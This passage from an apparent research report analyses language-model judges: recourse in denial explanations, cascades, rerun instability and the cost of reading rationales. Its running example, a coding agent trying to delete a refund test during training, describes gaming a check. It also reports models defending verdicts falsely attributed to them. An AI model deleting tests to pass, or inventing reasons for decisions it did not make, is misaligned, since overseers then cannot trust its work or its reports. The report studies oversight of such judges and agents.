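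The table shows how the average share of explanations that gave recourse fell as the number of reasons rose. The small models had 8 to 21 billion parameters.

| Reasons for the denial | Small open models | Small open models, asked to name every rule | Five leading models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 89% | 96% | 100% |
| 2 | 59% | 90% | 99% |
| 3 | 33% | 71% | 98% |
| 4 or more | 12% | 43% | 84% |

These figures are optimistic, because an explanation counts even if it doesn't say how the cited facts should change. In one test, three small models had to tell the person exactly what to change, and making those changes got the request allowed for only 17% to 21% of the explanations. Results were best when the prompt included every reason, as computed by the program. The same three models then gave recourse 95% of the time on average.

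Arunkumar V also asked three model judges to rate explanations from 1 to 5, and they gave 84% to 89% of them a 4 or 5 for correctness. The ratings were high mainly because the judges were asked whether the stated reasons were true of the case. In the housing example the reasons were true, and the judge had no instruction to look for other grounds. The judges were also lenient, since they rated explanations that named a true reason about the same as those that didn't.

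The judges did much better when asked whether changing exactly the named facts would get the request allowed. Given one explanation that offered recourse and one that didn't, GPT-6 Luna would rate the one that did higher about 97% of the time, compared with 92% for Gemma-4-31B and only 67% for Qwen3.8-27B. An agency that uses a judge to check its letters should therefore ask it this question, but should first test whether it answers accurately.

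The cases were artificial, so the results don't show how many real applicants have several grounds against them. No applicants took part. The rules were also exact, whereas a judge that weighs an application as a whole has no complete list of reasons to compute. But the agency can change the facts cited in the judge's rationale, rerun the judge and see whether the verdict changes. If it doesn't, the agency shouldn't suggest in its letter that those changes would be enough to change the decision.

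According to Arunkumar V, American credit rules require lenders to give the principal reasons for a refusal, and official guidance advises that more than four are unlikely to help the applicant. In the experiment, reversing a denial with four or more reasons required changing 4.5 facts on average, so a lender could comply with similar guidance and still leave an applicant with no way to succeed.

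In the three benefit systems, between 45% and 86% of the possible denials with several reasons depended on facts such as citizenship, so applicants couldn't reverse them by changing anything they could reasonably change. When no advice can work, the agency should tell the applicant so. The reasons are still useful to someone whose citizenship the agency has recorded wrongly, because contesting a decision requires only the disputed fact, while recourse requires overcoming every reason for the denial.

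In access control, listing every rule that blocked a request would help an attacker. An operator might reasonably give the full list to people applying for benefits and a shorter one to unknown users of a payment system.

### Scoring an agent in training

When a step-value judge gives the coding agent a 3 for trying to delete the refund test during training, nobody loses a home or an account, and neither Article 17 nor Article 86 gives anyone a right to an explanation of the score. Similar actions should still get similar scores because inconsistent scoring trains the agent badly, even though it isn't unfair to anyone.

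Other people do have a claim to know how the agent was trained. Developers want the judge's reasons so they can find its faults. Auditors need to check what the developers say about the agent, and the public has an interest in what a widely used agent has learned to do. Their claim concerns the training as a whole, so the most useful records are the scoring criteria, the judge's version, its error rates, the results of tests with changed cues, and the name of whoever approved its use. An auditor could use a sample of rationales to see how the judge applied the criteria, but would have little use for all 3.2 million.

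The AI Act takes a similar approach to the development of high-risk systems. Under Annex IV, a provider's technical documentation must describe the training methods and the rationale behind key design choices. The provider's staff can write that rationale once, so they don't need a judge to write one for every step.

London's case for accuracy is also stronger here than in housing or content moderation, because developers can measure whether agents trained with the judge do better work. Those measurements can still miss faults that appear only in unfamiliar tasks. That is a reason to keep some rationales for auditors, but it doesn't entitle any individual to one.

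This changes if the company uses the same judge after training to allow or block the agent's actions for customers. If the judge blocks a refund to someone with an expired card, that customer has a reason to ask why, even though the judge is still scoring single steps. A company might also use a step-value judge to train an agent that later rejects job applicants. A rejected applicant would need reasons for the decision, and the judge's rationales couldn't provide them because they were written months earlier about the agent's practice cases.

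## Producing rationales only where they are used

A developer can ask a judge for rationales only in a random sample of cases, in uncertain or high-stakes cases, or when somebody wants to read one. This removes most of the generation cost, but a rationale the judge writes later may describe a different decision from the one it is supposed to explain. In an illustrative calculation, writing rationales for every case is worth the cost once people read about 0.3% of them, if reading them leads people to correct more errors. If it leads people to correct fewer errors, writing rationales for every case isn't worthwhile at any token price.

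### Cheaper designs

The simplest design is to produce rationales for a random sample of judgements. In the training run described earlier, which had 3.2 million judgements, rationales for 1% of them would cost $40 instead of $4,000. That is still 32,000 rationales, more than anyone is likely to read. A random sample also shows how common a fault is, which a selection of unusual cases can't.

However, the sampled verdicts must come from the same judge as the rest. If the developer uses a score-only judge for 99% of cases and a rationale-first judge for the other 1%, the sample reveals only the faults of the rationale-first judge. The developer can avoid this by giving every case the same score-first prompt and stopping the judge after the score unless the case is in the sample. The judge then reaches its score in the same way every time.

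A developer can instead select cases by their stakes or by how uncertain the judge's verdict is. A simple program can pick out high-stakes actions, such as every deletion of a test. Selecting by uncertainty requires a signal from the judge, such as a probability near one half. *Dyve* (2025) describes a verifier that marks clear reasoning steps with a single token and analyses only uncertain ones at length. The router described earlier similarly turned on reasoning only where it predicted a benefit. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* recommends letting a judge answer "Unknown" when it lacks the information to decide, and that answer could also trigger a rationale.

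Disagreement between two cheap models is another possible trigger. In *LLMs as a Jury* (2026), two models answered each problem, and a panel of four took over only if they disagreed. This was as accurate as using all four models every time, and it averaged just over two calls per problem on two mathematics benchmarks and 3.2 to 3.4 on harder questions. *Is Escalation Worth It?* (2026) excludes confidence measures that need extra generation as triggers, because they add to the cost that the selection is meant to reduce.

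With rationales on request, the judge writes one only when a supervisor, auditor or applicant asks. Each request requires running the judge again on the whole input. At the earlier prices, without caching, this costs $0.003 for the input and $0.00125 for the rationale, or 3.4 times as much as writing the rationale when the case is first judged. Producing rationales on request is still cheaper overall than writing one for every case, unless people request them for more than 29% of cases.

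The judge can also fill in short fields for every case instead of writing a paragraph. For the refund test, these might be the rule number, the file and line, and the quoted requirement. *From Rubrics to Reliable Scores* (2026) uses a related method to grade essays, turning the rubric into a fixed checklist with a version number and a digital fingerprint, and assigning each item the type of evidence that can support it. Fields are easier to search and count than prose. For example, an auditor could list every verdict that cited a lapsed requirement. But fields can't easily show how a judge weighed several considerations against each other.

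### Decision models and language-model judges

Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, tested how much accuracy a developer gives up by using a judge that writes nothing. A *decision model* returns a probability for each permitted answer and no text. Rao and Callison-Burch compared two decision models, Jev (which scored household actions in an experiment described earlier) and Perplexity's Decider, with three fast, lower-priced language models: GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. Every judge made the same 5,003 judgements, each on whether or how well a text met one criterion. The texts included chemistry answers, medical advice, essays and dialogues, and the reference labels were human ratings.

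The language models cost 16 to 357 times as much as the decision models and took 5 to 350 times as long. When they judged one criterion at a time, Jev was significantly more accurate in 4 of 27 comparisons and significantly less accurate in 4. In 8 others, the data were precise enough to show that the difference was less than 5 points. The remaining 11 were inconclusive, so they don't show that the judges were equally good. The Decider was significantly more accurate in 8 comparisons and less accurate in 5.

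The cost difference between the language models and the decision models reflects more than the rationales. The language models wrote an explanation with each verdict, but they also reasoned beforehand and cost more per token. The decision models were also not adequate for every task. On essays by language learners, Jev matched the human rating only 13.4% of the time, compared with 29.8% for Gemini.

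Rao and Callison-Burch also simulated a *cascade*, in which a cheap judge decides every case and passes those where its confidence is low to a more expensive judge. The table gives the results with Jev as the cheap judge. They chose the confidence threshold on half of the texts and tested it on the other half. The cost column is for a cascade designed to match the most accurate language model.

| Texts | Accuracy compared with the best single judge | Cost compared with the best language model |
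|---|---|---|
| Chemistry answers | −1.0 points | 7% |
| Medical advice | +1.5 | 16% |
| Learners' essays | −0.1 | 100% |
| Single dialogue turns | −7.3 | 46% |
| Whole dialogues | −0.9 | 78% |
| Assistant replies | −0.9 | 36% |
| Long answers to questions | +0.6 | 39% |
| Replies in topical chats | −0.7 | 48% |
| Replies in personal chats | +0.8 | 31% |

The cascade cost less than half as much as the best language model on seven of the nine sets, but it rarely improved accuracy. Even with thresholds chosen on the texts used for testing, no cascade with these three language models beat the best single judge by more than 2.7 points.

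The main reason for Jev's small gains is that the judges made the same mistakes. Rao and Callison-Burch took Jev's 12 most confident errors from each of seven sets, 84 in all, and checked the language models' verdicts on them. In 96.0% of cases, the language model gave the same wrong answer as Jev. If the judges' errors had been independent, the figure would have been about 50%. For the Decider's most confident errors, it was 86.5%, compared with an expected 48%. Some of these "errors" are doubtful, because on the sets with several human raters, the raters had disagreed on 62 of Jev's 72 confident errors.

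Shared errors are a problem for selective rationales too. A cascade accepts confident verdicts without further review, so nobody would see a rationale for any of these 84. If a developer asked a language model to explain one, the model would probably make the same error and justify the wrong verdict. Developers who use a cascade should therefore also have people check a random sample of the confident verdicts before reading any explanation.

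### Escalating only uncertain verdicts

A cascade works better when the second judge is much stronger than the first. In *JEV-as-a-Judge*, Li, Miao and colleagues (2026) used Jev as the cheap judge and GPT-6 Astra as the expensive one to choose the better of two answers. With a threshold fixed in advance, the cascade sent 31% of 1,610 pairs to GPT-6. It was 0.9 points more accurate than GPT-6 alone and cost 41% as much. They then ran the cascade live on two more sets of pairs, with a new threshold for each.

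| Pairs | Sent to GPT-6 | Accuracy compared with GPT-6 alone | Fee compared with GPT-6 alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 25% | +1.3 points | 27% |
| JudgeBench | 65% | −0.7 | 67% |
| PPE (live test) | 68% | Same | 69% |
| More JudgeBench pairs (live test) | 89% | Same | 91% |

JudgeBench and PPE test whether answers are correct, in subjects such as mathematics and coding. Jev's confidence was often low on these, so the cascade saved less. But GPT-6 could correct many of Jev's mistakes, including 60 of the 75 on the original JudgeBench pairs. Rao and Callison-Burch used ratings that depend more on opinion, and their second judges were weaker, which may explain why their cascades gained so little.

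To choose a threshold, a developer runs both judges on about 100 labelled cases from the actual task and calculates how accurate the cascade would have been at each threshold. The developer wants the lowest threshold that loses no more than 2 points compared with the stronger judge. Because a threshold can do well on 100 cases by luck, Li and colleagues require

d̄ − 1.645 s / √n ≥ −0.02,

where d̄ is the cascade's accuracy minus the stronger judge's, s is the standard deviation of that difference across cases, and n is the number of cases. This rule reduced the risk of losing more than 2 points from about 45% to about 5%.

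A developer who knows what a wrong verdict costs can use that to set the threshold instead. GPT-6 cost about 1.2 cents per judgement. If a wrong verdict costs $50, sending a case to GPT-6 saves money if it lowers the chance of an error by more than 0.024 percentage points. A five-minute check by an engineer at $50 an hour costs $4.17, so it must lower that chance by more than 8 percentage points to save money. Developers can therefore afford to send far more cases to a stronger model than to a person.

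Confidence is a poor trigger for requesting a rationale when something misleads the judge. Li and colleagues measured how well Jev's confidence separated its right verdicts from its wrong ones, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The score was 0.84 when two answers had the same style, but 0.76 when the worse answer was more elaborate. On general prose with no reference text, the score was 0.50. All three judges tested on such prose had accuracy close to chance, though their confidence averaged over 90%.

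None of the judges in this experiment wrote a rationale, so the experiment shows only how to select cases. A developer could ask GPT-6 to give reasons for its verdicts on the cases it receives. Because those verdicts replace Jev's, GPT-6 would not have to explain a decision that another judge had already made.

### When the rationale comes later

Suppose a score-only judge gives the deletion of the refund test a 3, and the engineer asks why. The developer can run the judge again with a prompt that asks for a rationale before the score, but the rationale can influence the new score, which may be a 6. Even if the new score is also a 3, the first may have had a different cause.

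In *Behind Aggregate Scores*, Yorke (2026) measured how often a judge's verdicts change on a rerun. GPT-4.1 compared two models' answers to 500 mathematics and coding prompts and chose a winner or declared a tie for each. Yorke kept the model version fixed and set the temperature, which controls randomness, to zero. When the judge reasoned before its verdict, an identical rerun still changed 21.2% of the outcomes. The overall score moved by only about a point because the changes mostly cancelled out. When the judge returned only a label, reruns changed 2.0% to 7.0% of outcomes, depending on the prompt.

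The judge that reasoned first and the judge that gave only a label reached different outcomes on 41.6% of prompts. Most of the differences involved ties. The label-only judge called a tie on 31.4% of prompts where the other judge chose a winner, but it chose the opposite winner on only 4.0%. The label-only judge's prompt also left out the instructions to write a reference answer and look for errors, so the missing reasoning may not explain all of the differences.

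A label-only judge that gives the same verdict on every rerun isn't necessarily more reliable, because it can still prefer whichever answer comes first. On the SAGE tests described earlier, which don't measure reruns, Feng and colleagues found that judges were generally less consistent when they didn't write an explanation before the verdict.

People most want an explanation when the judge is uncertain, but reruns are least dependable in those cases. In Yorke's experiment, an identical rerun changed 43.4% of ties but only about 5% of outcomes where the judge had a strong preference. A developer who requests rationales only in uncertain cases is therefore selecting the cases where a later run is most likely to reach a different verdict.

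More runs can show what a judge usually decides. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) reports that a majority vote needed an average of 11 runs to have a 95% chance of matching the majority vote of 50 runs. Eleven rationale-first runs would cost about 5 cents at the earlier prices. They would show what the rationale-first judge usually decides, but they wouldn't explain why the score-only judge gave a 3.

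If a rerun disagrees with the original verdict, the developer should keep both verdicts and have a person review the case. Rerunning the judge until it agrees would hide the disagreement. If each rerun had an even chance of matching the original, four reruns would produce at least one match 94% of the time.

The developer could also show the judge its score of 3 and ask for the reasons. The rationale will then fit the score, but only because the judge writes it after seeing the score. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) tested what happens when the supplied verdict is wrong. Fifteen models chose between two responses and explained their choice. Wu then calmly told each model that it had preferred the other response and asked what made that one stronger. Nine models accepted the false claim in at most 1.5% of cases, and the other six in 4% to 33%.

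These models could still see their original reasons. When Wu had them give only a label at first, four models accepted the false account significantly more often, with DeepSeek-R1's acceptance rate rising from 1.5% to 51.7%. Six models almost never accepted it in either version. A developer can test a particular judge by supplying false scores and counting how often it defends them.

People aren't necessarily better at this. Wu also showed 50 people the response they had rejected as if they had chosen it, and they failed to notice the swap 91% of the time. An official who explains a decision months later, whether their own or a colleague's, may have the same problem.

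If a judge gives its score first and writes its rationale in the same run, there is no mix-up over which score the rationale explains, because the judge continues directly from its own output. The rationale still can't show that the stated reasons produced the score. *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?* (2026) adds that a model that is asked again makes a second decision.

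### What to store for a rerun

Anyone who wants to rerun a case later needs a record of what the judge received and how it ran:

- **Inputs.** The exact text, including the order of the answers and the versions of any files. A link isn't enough, because the file may change.
- **Model version.** The dated version, not just the product name, and the company that ran it. In one test by Rao and Callison-Burch, 13 providers handled requests for the same DeepSeek model.
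- **Prompt.** The full instructions, rubric and output format. *JudgeSense* (2026) reports that rewording a request lowered judges' agreement with themselves on all four tasks it tested, across 25 judges.
- **Sampling settings.** The temperature, any random seed, the reasoning effort and the limit on output length.

The record should also include the original output, any probabilities, and the rule used to turn them into a verdict. Otherwise nobody can tell whether the rerun matches the original.

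These records make a rerun possible but don't guarantee the same result. In a pilot for *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Pro judged 50 pairs of answers ten times each, with identical inputs and a temperature of zero. It gave the same verdict all ten times on only 80% of the pairs. Providers also retire old models, which makes an exact rerun impossible unless the developer has a copy. Having the judge write its reasons at the time is safer for decisions that people may contest years later.

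### How many rationales to read

If a fault appears in a share f of rationales, the chance that a random sample of n contains at least one example is

1 − (1 − f)<sup>n</sup>.

If a fraction f of rationales have a fault, the chance that a sample of n rationales includes none of them is (1 − f)<sup>n</sup>. A 95% chance of including at least one faulty rationale requires a sample of about 3/f. For a fault in 1% of rationales, that is about 300 rationales, and for a fault in one of every 100,000, it is about 300,000.

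Meeting a fault isn't the same as noticing it. If a reader recognises it with probability d each time, the chance of finding it becomes

1 − (1 − df)<sup>n</sup>.

If a fault appears in 1% of rationales and a reader notices it half the time, the reader has a 78% chance of finding it in 300 rationales and needs about 600 to reach 95%. This assumes that each example gives the reader an independent chance to notice the fault. If the reader doesn't know that the refund requirement has lapsed, reading more rationales that cite it won't help. The developer should then add a reader with different knowledge.

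The formula also applies only to faults that show in the text. Suppose a label changes 10% of verdicts but appears in only one of every 20 rationales for those verdicts, or 0.5% of all rationales. A reader would need about 600 samples for a 95% chance of seeing it mentioned, compared with 29 if it appeared in the rationale for every verdict it changed. If the label never appears, only the cue tests described earlier can reveal its influence.

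Reading at random is an inefficient way to find very rare faults, but the developer may know where they are likely to occur and can sample there instead. Suppose one action in 1,000 deletes a test, and the judge mishandles 1% of these deletions. The fault then affects one action in 100,000. A random sample of 300 deletions has the same 95% chance of including at least one mishandled deletion as a random sample of 300,000 actions.

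### When rationales repay their cost

The value of a rationale depends on whether anyone reads it and what that person then does. Suppose people read a share q of the rationales, and the verdict is wrong with probability e when they read one. If the verdict is wrong, the rationale changes by Δ the chance that they correct it, and each correction avoids a loss L. (Earlier, Δ meant the difference in a judge's accuracy.) If the verdict is right, the rationale increases by g the chance that they overturn it, which causes a loss M.

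The expected benefit from corrections is eΔL, and the expected harm from wrong reversals is (1 − e)gM. Reading costs t. The judge's cost of writing the rationale, c, applies to every case, whether or not anyone reads it. The value per judgement is therefore

V = q[eΔL − (1 − e)gM − t] − c.

If the part in brackets is positive, producing a rationale for every case is worthwhile once q exceeds c divided by that part. If it is negative, reading the rationales does more harm than good, so no value of q makes producing them worthwhile.

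The following inputs are illustrative, not measured. Suppose 10% of verdicts are wrong (e = 0.1), a rationale raises the chance of correcting one by 20 percentage points (Δ = 0.2), and a wrong verdict costs $50. It also adds a 2% chance of overturning a right verdict (g = 0.02), which costs $5. Reading takes 36 seconds and costs $0.50, and writing costs $0.00125. The part in brackets is

0.1 × 0.2 × $50 − 0.9 × 0.02 × $5 − $0.50 = $1.00 − $0.09 − $0.50 = $0.41.

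Producing a rationale for every case breaks even when people read about 0.3% of them, since $0.00125 divided by $0.41 is about 0.003. In the training run, 0.3% would be nearly 10,000 rationales.

The table changes some of these inputs and keeps the rest.

| Change | Value of reading one | Share people must read |
|---|---|---|
| None | $0.41 | 0.3% |
| Uncertain cases, 40% wrong | $3.44 | 0.04% |
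| Confident cases, 2% wrong | −$0.40 | Never pays |
| Five-minute check, costing $4.17 | −$3.26 | Never pays |
| Five-minute check, $500 loss | $5.74 | 0.02% |
| Rationale lowers corrections, Δ = −0.05 | −$0.84 | Never pays |

If Δ is −0.05, rationales lose money at any token price, because they take up readers' time and lead them to correct fewer errors. A negative Δ is realistic, since in the Google DeepMind experiment, readers who saw a judge's reasoning and verdicts did worse than unaided readers on cases the judge got wrong. With the other inputs unchanged, reading rationales is worth the cost only if Δ is at least about 0.12.

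The price of tokens matters much less. Halving it would reduce the share that people must read from 0.3% to 0.15%, but couldn't turn a negative value into a positive one. Developers would therefore gain more from choosing the right cases for people to read than from cheaper text.

A reader who spends 36 seconds probably can't open the refund test and the specification, so a gain of 20 points may be too optimistic. In the five-minute rows, the reader has time for a thorough check, which makes that gain more plausible. But with a 10% error rate, the check pays only if a wrong verdict costs more than about $213. Short fields might help by taking the engineer straight to the relevant line. If they save more time than they take to read, t is negative.

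The formula also assumes that verdicts whose rationales people open are as likely to be wrong as any others. If people mostly ask about verdicts that look wrong, e should be the error rate among those verdicts. Writing rationales only on request eliminates the cost of unread ones, so it is worthwhile whenever the value of reading one exceeds the cost of the rerun, about 0.4 cents. That value should be calculated with a smaller Δ, because a rationale from a rerun may explain a different decision from the original one.

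### One fault, many verdicts

The calculation so far counts only the verdict the reader is looking at. A reader who finds a fault in the rubric or the grading code can also prevent mistakes in later cases.

Anthropic reports that its model Opus 4.5 at first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a benchmark for AI agents. A researcher found that the grading rejected "96.12" where it expected "96.124991…", that some task descriptions were ambiguous, and that some tasks had random results nobody could reproduce exactly. After Anthropic fixed these problems and gave the model a less restrictive setup, the score rose to 95%, though the new setup may account for part of the increase. Anthropic recommends reading a sample of transcripts every week. Wu describes a scoring bug in the UltraFeedback data set that people found only by manual inspection, months after the data set was released. Correcting it changed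 which response had the highest rating in nearly half of the examples.

These were faults in tasks and scoring, and people could find them without a judge's rationale. A developer valuing rationales should count only how much they raise the chance of finding a fault. Suppose a fault makes 1% of verdicts wrong, each wrong verdict costs $50, and the developer expects 10,000 more judgements. A $500 repair that prevents 80% of these errors would avoid 80 wrong verdicts and save $4,000, so the net gain from finding the fault is $3,500.

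If engineers review 300 actions and recognise the fault 30% of the time from the action and verdict alone, they have a 59% chance of finding it. Rationales that raise the recognition rate to 50% increase that chance to 78%, which is worth about $640. Reading the rationales costs $150 and writing them costs about 40 cents, so the net gain is about $490. With 100,000 later judgements instead of 10,000, the net gain would be about $7,100.

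This benefit can exist even when Δ is negative, because an auditor who reviews old cases doesn't decide them. The auditor can trust individual verdicts too much and still notice that 30 rationales cite the same lapsed requirement. But an auditor persuaded by most of the rationales may also recognise fewer faults, and the benefit disappears if auditors recognise faults no more often with rationales than without them.

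The benefit also depends on the fault being reasonably common. A fault in one of every 100,000 verdicts would affect about 32 of the next 3.2 million. Reading 300,000 random rationales to find it would cost $150,000, which would be worthwhile only if each of those wrong verdicts cost about $5,000 or more.
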